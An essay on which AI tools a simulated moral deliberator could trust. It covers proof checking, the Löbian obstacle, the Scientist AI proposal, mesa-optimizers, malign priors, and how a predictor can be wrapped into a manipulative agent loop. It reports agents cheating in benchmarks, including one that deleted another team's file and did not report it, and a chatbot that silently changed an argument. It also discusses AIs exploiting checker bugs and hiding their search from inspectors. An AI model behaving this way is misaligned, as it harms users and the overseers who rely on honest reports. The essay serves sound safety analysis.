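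OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker catches every wrong sign, so a rule that allowed the release of only checked proofs would have stopped them.

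The same requirement would also have held back more than half of the release, most of which was presumably right. How much this matters depends on how long formalization takes. OpenAI promised to add Lean code as it obtained it, and Ines has centuries available for formalization.

The larger theorems suggest that size and difficulty are no great obstacle to formal verification. Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof was spread over thousands of journal pages. In November an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, already in Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) recounts how mathematicians hurried to check it with a program Breitner had just finished. Ines could have learned whether the Riemann hypothesis was true by checking a proof from a prover she didn't trust at all.

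Requiring verified tools on an unlimited T does not shrink the complexity class of answerable questions. Whenever a program halts with an answer, the record of its steps can serve as a proof of that answer, so every question in R can still be answered.

### What has no formal statement

But few of the questions that the deliberation exists to settle have a formal statement.

Formal methods can still help with some parts of ethics. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Theorems like his are useful because they save people from looking for something that doesn't exist. Ines could use her prover to derive hundreds of them and learn which of her moral principles conflict. But she can't use it to decide which principle to give up, because that depends on how bad it would be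 to give up each one, and she has no axioms for that.

Predictions raise a different problem, because she can verify that a program correctly solves a given set of equations for the climate, but not that the climate follows those equations. She also loses the simpler help she got from her assistant in the first week, such as summarizing ten thousand pages of notes, because nobody can write down what makes a summary fair.

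Of the tools she built that week, the group could therefore keep the proof searcher but not the assistant. It would have to work without the assistant when answering questions that no proof can settle.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A checker compares a proof with a formal statement. It has no access to what Ines meant by the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in two lines of code:

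for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because zero counts as a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. The mistake does no harm here, since a false statement has no proof. It is worse to write a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one, for example by leaving out the second condition on sorting. The prover will then find a proof, and Ines will believe something that nobody has shown.

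An expert can catch a mistake in two lines of Lean, but stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's proof had succeeded.

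People also misread what a proof covers. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A hurried reader who saw that Lean had accepted the code would wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

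The explanation that accompanies a proof may also be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot switched to the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof.

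They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean code proves the theorem, but does not verify the written argument. They also show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than determining whether a program halts.

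The prover can put anything in its explanation and still have its proof accepted. This matters a good deal if Ines reads the explanation to improve her own thinking, but hardly at all if she only needs to know that the theorem is true.

### Faults in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a simple claim about whole numbers that people have tested for decades without finding an exception. He had produced it with the help of AI, and Lean's kernel wrongly accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check certain parts of a complicated type of definition, and the file exploited this. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover that knew the trick could have "proved" any statement.

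Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. People were more worried that the file had also passed nanoda, a second, independently written checker. It passed through an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed about a week earlier. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) compared a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down at the same moment as the first. Its author knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later de Moura gave some evidence in favor of second checkers, reporting that a search with a specialized AI had found several more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them.

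The better remedy is to verify the checker. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude in writing a checker called con-leche and proving that it never accepts a contradiction. De Moura (2026) cautions in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that bugs might remain in the compiler and other software con-leche needs to run. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language so that one such bug would be unlikely to affect both versions.

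The second reservation doesn't apply to Ines, because T is a definition and has no compiler. But she is worse off than Lean's users in another respect, because the designers must choose the checker before the deliberation starts and nobody can repair it if someone later finds a hole. Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But a prover that wanted to influence the verdict would have a motive to exploit a bug in the checker, and perhaps three hundred years to find one.

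### True answers that steer

Even if the statement to be proved is right and the checker is perfect, a prover has some influence wherever the specification leaves it a choice. Suppose Ines asks for a resource-sharing rule that meets five conditions, and a proof that it does. If a thousand rules qualify, the prover picks which one she sees. It could pick one that concentrates power after two centuries, since none of her conditions addresses that.

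She can close this gap by asking for the qualifying rule that comes first in alphabetical order. Then only one answer is correct, so the prover can only return that answer or return nothing. But she gets an arbitrary rule instead of a good one, and proving that no earlier rule qualifies may be far harder than finding one that does. If she asks for the *best* rule, she needs a formula for "best".

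### The Löbian obstacle

After a century, Ines might want her tools to approve other tools so that she no longer has to examine each specification herself. This raises a logical problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and named after the logician Martin Löb.

Let F be a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules in which one can carry out proofs. Suppose that program A does something only if it can prove in F that the action is safe. A wants to build a successor, B, which follows the same rule but is faster and will think of actions that A hasn't considered. Soares and Fallenstein point out that A can't simply check everything B would do. If it could, B would not be smarter. So A has to approve B by a general argument:

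1. B will take an action only if F proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever F proves is true.
3. So whatever B does will be safe.

The second step is the problem. By Löb's theorem, if F proves "if F proves X, then X", F also proves X. Here X is "this action is safe". If A could establish the second step within F for every action, F would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones.

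A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let F₁ be F with the added axiom that F's proofs are reliable, F₂ be F₁ with the added axiom that F₁'s proofs are reliable, and so on. A program that reasons in F₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in F₉, but the tenth successor reasons in plain F and cannot approve any successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the general point that each agent in the sequence must have a weaker logic than the one before.

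The obstacle concerns the strength of a program's logic, not how clever the program is. Ines can replace her prover with one a million times faster, and as long as T's original checker still checks the proofs, nobody has to show that the new prover is trustworthy. She meets the obstacle if she wants to replace the *checker* with an equally strong one, or to let a tool approve others without going back to T. Con-leche shows how people deal with this in practice. The proof that it is consistent assumes that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians accept from long experience. Ines could make that kind of judgment too, but a program that acts only on proofs in F could not.

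Researchers have found several partial remedies. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents, each with a provable reason to activate the next, whose logic never falls below a strength fixed at the start. It also proposes a theory that covers both what is true and what an agent may *assert*. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops some of the usual principles about knowledge and belief, because an agent that can reason about itself cannot hold all of them without contradiction.

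Another approach is to stop requiring certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason in probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. Soares and Fallenstein had been less hopeful, because many of the same difficulties reappeared in early probabilistic logics. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

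*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a system that accepts a change to itself only if the change comes with a proof, and concludes that better measures of quality aren't enough. The system also has to limit how long it evaluates each proposal and how many it considers. "Probably trustworthy for a limited period" is a weak guarantee for a verdict that can't be corrected. The designers would do better to keep one checker throughout and accept that the deliberators can never upgrade it.

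### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a research programme, called *guaranteed safe AI*, to apply verification to AI systems in the real world. This approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect everything else; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. ARIA, a British research agency, put £59 million into a related programme that Dalrymple led.

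Critics have mostly attacked the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is only about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the human body, for example, that is accurate enough to prove a new molecule won't hurt anyone. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* had similarly argued ten years earlier that an agent that proves things about its environment has to start from assumed probabilities, so its proofs are no more reliable than ordinary statistics. It added that AI had succeeded by moving away from logic and toward learning from data. Supporters can reply that a world model can use cautious assumptions and allow for its own errors, and that even a narrow guarantee, such as one for a power grid controller, would be valuable.

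By late 2026 the programme's prospects look very uneven. Writing proofs used to be too slow and expensive for large systems, but AI now writes them by the million lines. The zlib translation and the verified checkers suggest that guarantees for ordinary software are becoming practical. However, people can write down a specification for such software, and its world model is little more than a description of a computer. Faster proof-writing doesn't define "harm" or establish how a molecule behaves in the liver.

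The critics' main objection does not apply to a simulated deliberation, because the designers define Ines's world and know its laws exactly. They could prove that a program on T never writes to the output, never exceeds its memory and never starts another program. But they most need to prove that the program's replies won't lead her to a worse verdict, and no existing specification covers that.

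## Allowing only tools that do not act as agents

The designers could also allow unverified advisers, as long as those advisers have no goals they could advance by misleading Ines. This rule permits only non-agentic tools, so she would give up the assistant from her first week. She could replace it with a program that only tells her how likely things are.

### The tool AI dispute

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people who worried about dangerous AI had overlooked a safer kind, which he called *tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent system could work as a tool.

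Yudkowsky replied that a tool still has to select what to show. Drivers choosing a route care about a few things, such as time and tolls, but a plan for curing a disease has more consequences than anyone could read. A tool that reports the important ones needs an accurate model of what people consider important, and building that model is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen added that agents would displace tools even if tools were safer. Software that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than software that doesn't, and a system that picks its own experiments learns faster than one that only receives data. He was right about the market, since companies now compete to sell agents. But Ines has no competitors and can wait, so only his point about learning applies to her.

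### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for a non-agentic tool, the Scientist AI, which it describes as a system that explains the world without acting on it. The paper divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness (whether it prefers some outcomes to others) and intelligence. A Scientist AI should have high intelligence, few affordances and no goals.

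Their 2025 design has two components. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories, to avoid becoming overconfident in any one of them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed version with four parts.

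1. *Contextualization* rewrites the training data. If a chronicle says that plague killed half a town, the data will say that a chronicler *wrote* this, with the date and source. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved results enter as facts.
2. The *Predictor* takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets 0.05.
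3. The *Explainer* suggests other statements that bear on the question, such as "the chronicler worked for a rival town". The Predictor estimates how likely each of these is and uses them to improve its answer.
4. The *Scaffold* is ordinary code, open to inspection, that passes answers to the user. It first asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of some harm that the designers have named, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

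The Explainer is allowed to be biased or even manipulative, because the Predictor judges whatever it suggests. The Predictor has to be neutral, and the designers try to ensure this through its training. A predictor rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to make them come true, as a footballer could by predicting his team's defeat and then playing badly. Bengio and colleagues therefore require *consequence-invariance*, meaning that training compares the Predictor's answers with a fixed set of data, and nothing that results from those answers can affect its score.

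They also derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

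The algebra is short, but showing that C and R are small is hard. One example in the 2026 paper, meant to make a small R plausible, is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm a hundred users, it might have to approve a hundred bad replies for each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. C should be small because the training signal contains nothing about consequences, so it can't directly favor dangerous Predictors.

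This argument works less well for Ines than for a chatbot company. It covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and it excludes honest mistakes. Ines submits one verdict, and one wrong answer about the effects of her formula could ruin it. The Scaffold's check doesn't help much either, because the designers would have to define the harm as "a worse verdict", and they set up the deliberation because they couldn't say which verdicts are worse. Bengio and colleagues similarly concede that a definition of harm that held up under strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

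### What exists so far

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. LawZero's research page reports no results from a trained Scientist AI. The one experiment listed there showed that existing language models can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity.

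The 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It suggests testing the safety argument by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would prove little. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Choosing this limit today would mean relying on a design that nobody has shown to work at scale.

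### What Ines could still ask

If it did work, Ines would lose less than she would under a rule that allowed only verified tools. She could ask how many people died in a particular famine, whether a drug shortens lives, or how likely a mathematical conjecture is to be true. She could also get help summarizing her notes, because the Predictor could estimate the chance that she would say a given summary left out something important if she read all the notes.

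She might lose nothing by the complexity measure, because a proof searcher has no goals in the ordinary sense and would still be allowed. But she could no longer delegate, so her copies would have to plan their own research, run their own meetings and write their own drafts.

The deliberators would also have to make the moral judgments. Contextualization turns "torture is wrong" into a record that a certain person said so, and Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the Predictor would converge on moral truth, if there is any. LawZero notes that the Predictor can estimate whether an act breaks a moral principle without caring about it. This division of labor is close to what many designers would want. Ines gets facts from a source that has no stake in her conclusion, and she decides how much they matter morally.

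*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, suggests that a public version of the system should refuse questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. Most users would lose little from this safeguard, but Ines would lose a lot, because ethics is largely about agents. She would want to know how people would live under a proposed law, or what the losing side in a war would have accepted. Even her question about the summary is about what an agent would say.

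Questions about the deliberators themselves cause a different problem. Suppose Ines asks how likely the group is to accept a certain theory by the end of the year. If the answer is 90%, the doubters may give up and the group will accept it, but if the answer is 10%, its supporters may give up and the group will reject it. Either answer would turn out to be accurate, so whatever determines which one is given also determines the group's opinion. The usual remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In the ordinary world people can only guess, but T could find out by running a second group of copies who never see it.

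### From predictor to agent

Anybody who has a good predictor can turn it into an agent with a short loop:

1. List the actions available now.
2. For each one, ask the predictor how likely the desired result is if someone takes it.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the next question, and start again.

Suppose the desired result is "every copy has signed this draft by Friday" and the loop acts by sending messages. It might flatter one copy, frighten another and send a third so many objections that she signs out of exhaustion. The predictor's answers are not slanted toward getting the draft signed. The manipulation comes from step 3, which selects whichever messages would achieve that result.

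Bengio and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and noted that a user could build such a loop unintentionally. Their system has no memory between questions, so identical questions get identical answers. Step 4 adds that memory from outside. The 2026 safety result doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, although LawZero lists such extensions among its current research directions.

### World models and agents

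Prediction and agency are closely related. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. They treat the environment as a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, with fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "fetch the key, then open the door", or a choice between such sequences. The agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible rate by a fraction of at most δ.

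The proof extracts the predictions from the agent's choices. Imagine a door that sometimes sticks. Someone offers the agent two goals and accepts either: push the door a hundred times and have it open at most thirty times, or push it a hundred times and have it open more than thirty. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent pursues the likelier one. By repeating the offer with numbers other than thirty, an observer can find where the agent switches and so estimate how often the door opens. If the true probability is p, the estimate is wrong by at most

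√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When p is one half and n is 201, a perfect agent reveals the probability to within 0.05, and an agent that succeeds half as often reveals it to within about 0.07. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. But Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover a useful model from the behavior of an agent that looks only one step ahead, even a perfect one.

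According to the theorem, general agents contain world models. It doesn't imply that world models are agents, and many aren't. A tide table, for example, predicts the tides but takes no actions. Someone who bans agents can therefore allow predictors without contradiction.

However, a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. As Richens and colleagues point out, planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a way of acting. The loop above is a crude form of planning. Learning the model is usually most of the work, so if a designer gives Ines an excellent predictor, she can build the rest of an agent in an afternoon.

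The theorem may apply only loosely to the deliberation itself. It assumes the agent can return to any earlier state, but Ines can't go back to never having read an argument unless T restores a saved copy of her.

### When a prediction is another AI's work

A predictor can also cause trouble without any loop. Suppose Ines asks for the text of the best book on ethics published in 2150. The prediction depends on who is likely to write that book, and the author could be an AI with aims of its own. If such an AI is the most likely author, an accurate prediction is the book it would write, including anything it would put there to influence readers. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues analyzed this problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

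The danger grows with the quality of what she asks for. Say the predictor gives a 5% chance that such an AI will be writing the leading books by 2150. If people and AI were equally likely to produce a book of the requested standard, the chance that an AI wrote it would stay at 5%. But suppose the AI would reach that standard half the time, and people only one time in a thousand. The chance then becomes

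(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 96%.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested several remedies. The user can ask only for work that people could plausibly have produced, and split a hard task into parts that each need less ability. She can ask about the past, or about a future in which something has delayed advanced AI. She can also ask about a world where people have learned to build AI that shares their aims, though a hostile AI might fake the signs of such a world. Hubinger and colleagues thought these methods could get useful work out of a predictor, but only up to a level somewhat beyond human ability.

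Some of this is easier to arrange in a simulation. The designers can end the training data at a date before AI wrote much text, although a good predictor might still foresee what came next. If Ines asks what her own group would conclude after another century, the predictor has no hostile AI to imitate, as long as the group hasn't built one and the rule continues to hold.

A Scientist AI offers another remedy, because Ines can ask it whether a claim is true instead of what somebody will write about it. This works well for questions like the date of a battle. But the Predictor may have no fact to estimate when she asks whether betraying a friend is worse than letting a stranger die, and she will be tempted to ask what wise people would write. She can do this even if the Predictor gives only probabilities because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, someone can use it to continue a text by asking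 how likely each possible next word is.

An unlimited T would let her avoid training. She could run every program up to some length for a fixed number of steps, discard those that fail to reproduce the data, and give more weight to the shorter programs that remain. This is close to the ideal calculation that the Predictor only approximates, and it involves no neural network that could pick up goals during training.

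But some of the surviving programs might simulate worlds with inhabitants. Christiano suggested in 2016 that the inhabitants could work out that somebody was using this kind of calculation, and make their program match the data until a prediction mattered. Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that hidden agendas would survive. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so even ten bits of hidden instructions would cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. A network with limited computing power would also predict less well if it used some of that power to scheme.

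The second reason doesn't apply to an unlimited computer. The first is weaker than it looks, because a short program that simulates a simple universe can produce agents without anyone writing instructions for them. Nobody knows whether such programs would carry much weight in practice. Still, giving Ines unlimited computing power would be an odd way to try to make her predictor safer.

### Two ways to define an agent

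T can enforce a ban on agents only if somebody defines "agent". Researchers have offered two kinds of definition that are exact enough to try.

In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a causal definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. To test for this, an experimenter changes what the system's actions do, gives it a chance to adapt, and checks whether its behavior changes.

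The other measures how well a goal explains what the system does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues begin with a goal and ask how someone would behave who tended to choose the actions that served it best. They adjust the strength of that tendency until it predicts the system's real choices as well as possible. For a single decision, the score is the average of

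log₂(probability given to the action it took × number of actions available).

Random behavior scores zero. A system that always takes the one best action out of two scores one bit.

| System | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | How well does a goal predict its actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, unless the test includes the engineer, who would rewire it | Perfectly, but with two actions the most it can score is one bit per decision |
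| Chess program | Yes, if it looks ahead using the new rules. No, if it plays from a stored list of moves | Well: up to about five bits per move when there are thirty legal moves |
| Language model trained only to predict text | Not through training. In use it may, if the prompt describes somebody who learns of the change | Badly for goals about the outside world, very well for the goal of writing as people write |

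Whether a thermostat passes the causal test for agency depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone rewires it so that "on" cools the room, the thermostat will still switch on when the room is cold, so it fails the test by itself. An engineer would notice and fix the wiring, so the thermostat and engineer together pass. Under the same test, two chess programs could play identically under the normal rules even though only one of them counts as an agent.

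Language models are hard to classify under this rule. Developers train a language model on a fixed body of text, so it would have learned the same things even if its outputs had different effects. But if a prompt describes a burglar who finds that his usual key now sets off the alarm, the model will probably write that he tries the window. The output adapts to the key's new effect because the model is predicting someone who would adapt. Fornasiere and colleagues treat such a model as having no goals while it only predicts, but add that surrounding code, or further training on people's approval, can easily give it some.

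The measure also gives strange results when used as a legal threshold. If the bits are added up over time, a thermostat that makes one clear-cut decision every minute collects more than half a million a year, while a chess program collects at most 200 in a forty-move game. Averaging the bits over decisions hides rare but important choices. A program could act at random a million times and pursue a goal once, when Ines was about to sign the verdict, and its average would be almost zero.

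The test also depends on which goals the designers think to include. If they allow goals about the system's own output, any program that always gives the same response to the same input scores perfectly on the goal of giving those responses. If they allow only goals on a list, a program with an unlisted goal may pass.

Unlike a real laboratory, T can rerun an entire training process with altered consequences and compare the results exactly. But it can't try every alteration, and a program might respond only to one that nobody tried. Rice's theorem rules out a general check for agency under either definition, so neither would work as a rule for T to apply to all programs. Both would still help Ines examine a particular program.

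### Regulating the recipe

The designers can get further by regulating how programs are made. T could contain one fixed procedure for making predictors, with a fixed set of data, a fixed formula for scoring answers, and no way to feed the results of an answer back into training. T could also erase the predictor's memory after every question. It can enforce all of this mechanically. Bengio and colleagues similarly consider consequence-invariance hard to certify from a system's behavior but possible to build into the training objective. They haven't yet worked out exactly how their informal ban on rewarding consequences relates to the formal property.

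The allow-list has to cover everything T runs, not only the predictor. If Ines could also write ordinary programs, she could train her own predictor or put the approved one in a loop. T should therefore show the predictor's answers only on a deliberator's screen and never pass them to another program. Ines would lose a lot of automation. Someone who asks one question a minute, eight hours a day, gets through about 175,000 a year. That is plenty for research, but planning by trial and error would be very slow.

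The rule also needs an exemption for Ines and her copies, who are agents by any reasonable definition. The exemption is easy to write if it names them instead of describing them. The rule can allow T's instruction for running H (the model of Ines) and forbid all other agents.

Unfortunately, an exempt person can run the loop herself. A copy convinced she is right could ask the predictor which message would get each of the others to sign, send it, and ask again. With enough copies, as in HCH, a group could do this on a large scale. T can't tell which questions are manipulative, since "what would change her mind?" may come from a manipulator or from someone trying to understand a friend. T could let every copy read the others' questions, which would at least make such a campaign hard to hide. Beyond that, the designers would be relying on the copies' promise not to use the predictor on one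 another, and a single copy who broke it could change the verdict.

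## Banning open-ended optimizers

A ban on agents still allows one kind of program that could ruin the verdict. Suppose Ines writes a program that goes through every possible text of up to 3,000 characters, asks a copy of her to grade each one as an answer to a moral question, and prints the text with the highest grade. The program has no goals in the world and would run the same way if nobody read the result. But the text it prints could mislead her more thoroughly than a hostile adviser could, because of all those texts it is the one she finds hardest to reject.

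This program is an *open-ended optimizer* because it doesn't stop until it has found the best text. A ban on such optimizers would also forbid the training run that produced the assistant in her first week. It would allow her proof searcher, which stops at the first valid proof, and some simple agents, such as a robot that refills its tank when the garden needs water. The robot pursues a goal but does very little searching.

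### What counts as optimization

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how rare the result is:

bits of optimization = log₂(1 ÷ share of possibilities that score at least as well).

The best of a trillion equally likely drafts represents about 40 bits of optimization, and a random draft from the better half represents at least one bit. The formula measures the result regardless of how it was produced, so a lucky guess can score as high as a long search.

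Alex Flint suggested in 2020 that a system optimizes if it reaches the same small set of states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it along the way. This covers both a person building a house and a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In 2019, Hubinger and four colleagues had defined an optimizer more narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. That excludes the ball but includes a chess program that looks ahead. Their definition is harder to apply than Flint's, because someone has to find the search and the objective among the billions of numbers in a trained network.

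### A search that finds a persuasive mistake

Christiano's account of considered judgment relied on brute-force search. It lets Ines consult her own settled answers while she works on a new question, so she can find the best of something as long as she can reliably tell which of two options is better. To find the best text, one copy of Ines asks a second for the best text that starts with a letter from A to M, asks a third for the best of the rest, and returns whichever she prefers. Those two copies split their shares in the same way. The tree of copies is astronomically large, but each copy makes only one comparison.

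Christiano warned that such a search might find a very persuasive but inaccurate answer. The danger grows as the search covers more drafts. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy grades each draft out of 100. One draft in a thousand is a good answer and gets 90. One in a billion is a bad answer that gets 99 because of a blind spot that Ines and all her copies share. The rest get less than 90.

| Drafts searched | Good drafts among them | Chance that the winner is a bad answer |
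|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | About 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | About 1 million | 63% |
| 1 trillion | About 1 billion | Almost certain |

After the first few thousand drafts, a larger search adds risk without benefiting her. A limit on copies might not prevent a larger search. If grading a draft takes an hour, a trillion drafts take about 114 million copy-years, well within the cap of a billion in the earlier example.

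Stopping early doesn't help either. If Ines asks for the first draft that scores at least 95, only bad drafts qualify. A stopping rule is safe when everything that satisfies it is acceptable. This holds for a rule that requires a valid proof, but not for one that requires an argument Ines finds convincing.

Christiano's remedy is to search for flaws as well. If the winning draft is bad, a search through all possible objections should include the one that exposes it. But the search also includes persuasive but wrong objections, and it can turn up one of these against a good draft. The remedy works only if true objections usually persuade her more than false ones, and a blind spot shared by all the copies would also affect how they judge objections.

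### Optimizers that training creates

A search can also produce a program that does its own searching, which Hubinger and his colleagues called a *mesa-optimizer*. The usual example is evolution, which selected people's ancestors for how many descendants they left and produced people who make plans for their own purposes and use contraception. Training might produce mesa-optimizers because a short program can perform well by searching. A chess program that looks a few moves ahead is far shorter than a list of the right move in every position.

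Ines's assistant could be a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that is itself an optimizer. A rule against enormous searches might apply to the training run, but that is over by the time she talks to the assistant. The assistant might compare only a dozen possible replies before it answers. If it chooses among them by some measure other than honesty, even that small search may be enough to mislead her.

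Training might not produce a program with the wrong aims. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) notes that researchers don't understand well which programs training favors, and he thinks it entirely possible that training discourages such programs. He also describes microscope AI, a plan in which people train a predictor and study its internals to find out what it has learned. They never let it make decisions, and they stop if they find it optimizing anything.

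This plan depends on telling prediction from optimization, and Hubinger doubted that a clean distinction exists. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this person here?" probably has to run some kind of search. A program might also learn to hide its search before anyone noticed it. He thought inspecting a finished program could plausibly reveal a slightly wrong aim, but probably not if the program was actively deceiving the inspectors.

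Another reply is to allow inner searches as long as they are *myopic*. A myopic program chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, without considering the output's consequences. Hubinger hopes that myopia is easier to verify than the absence of deception. Myopia would suit Ines because a myopic program wouldn't choose outputs in order to steer her. But she would need a reliable way to look inside the program, and T doesn't provide one.

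### What trained systems do for a score

Recent tests measure how often trained systems satisfy a score in ways their users didn't want. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

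The figures are rough because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an error range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Other measurements probably miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, detects it with an automated monitor and treats the rates as lower bounds. Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what anyone else had done.

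These results suggest that we can learn little from a program's score about how the program got it. They don't show that the models contain inner optimizers, since an agent could delete a file out of a learned habit. The low figures are more reassuring for companies than for Ines. At 0.8%, an adviser would cheat about eight times in a thousand tasks. Gray Swan can count cheats because it knows what its tasks are for, but nobody could write such a test for advice on open moral questions.

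### Searching through every program

The brute-force predictor that Ines could run instead of training one has a stranger problem. It relies on the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* defines this as a weighting of all programs that take no input and print text. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

Christiano argued that this prior may be *malign*, because the inhabitants of a simulated universe could take over its predictions. They would guess what data the prior's users have, and arrange a conspicuous part of their own universe so that reading it gives exactly that data. When a prediction matters, they would write whatever serves their purposes there. If the programs that contain them outweigh the programs that predict without manipulation, they choose what Ines's prediction says.

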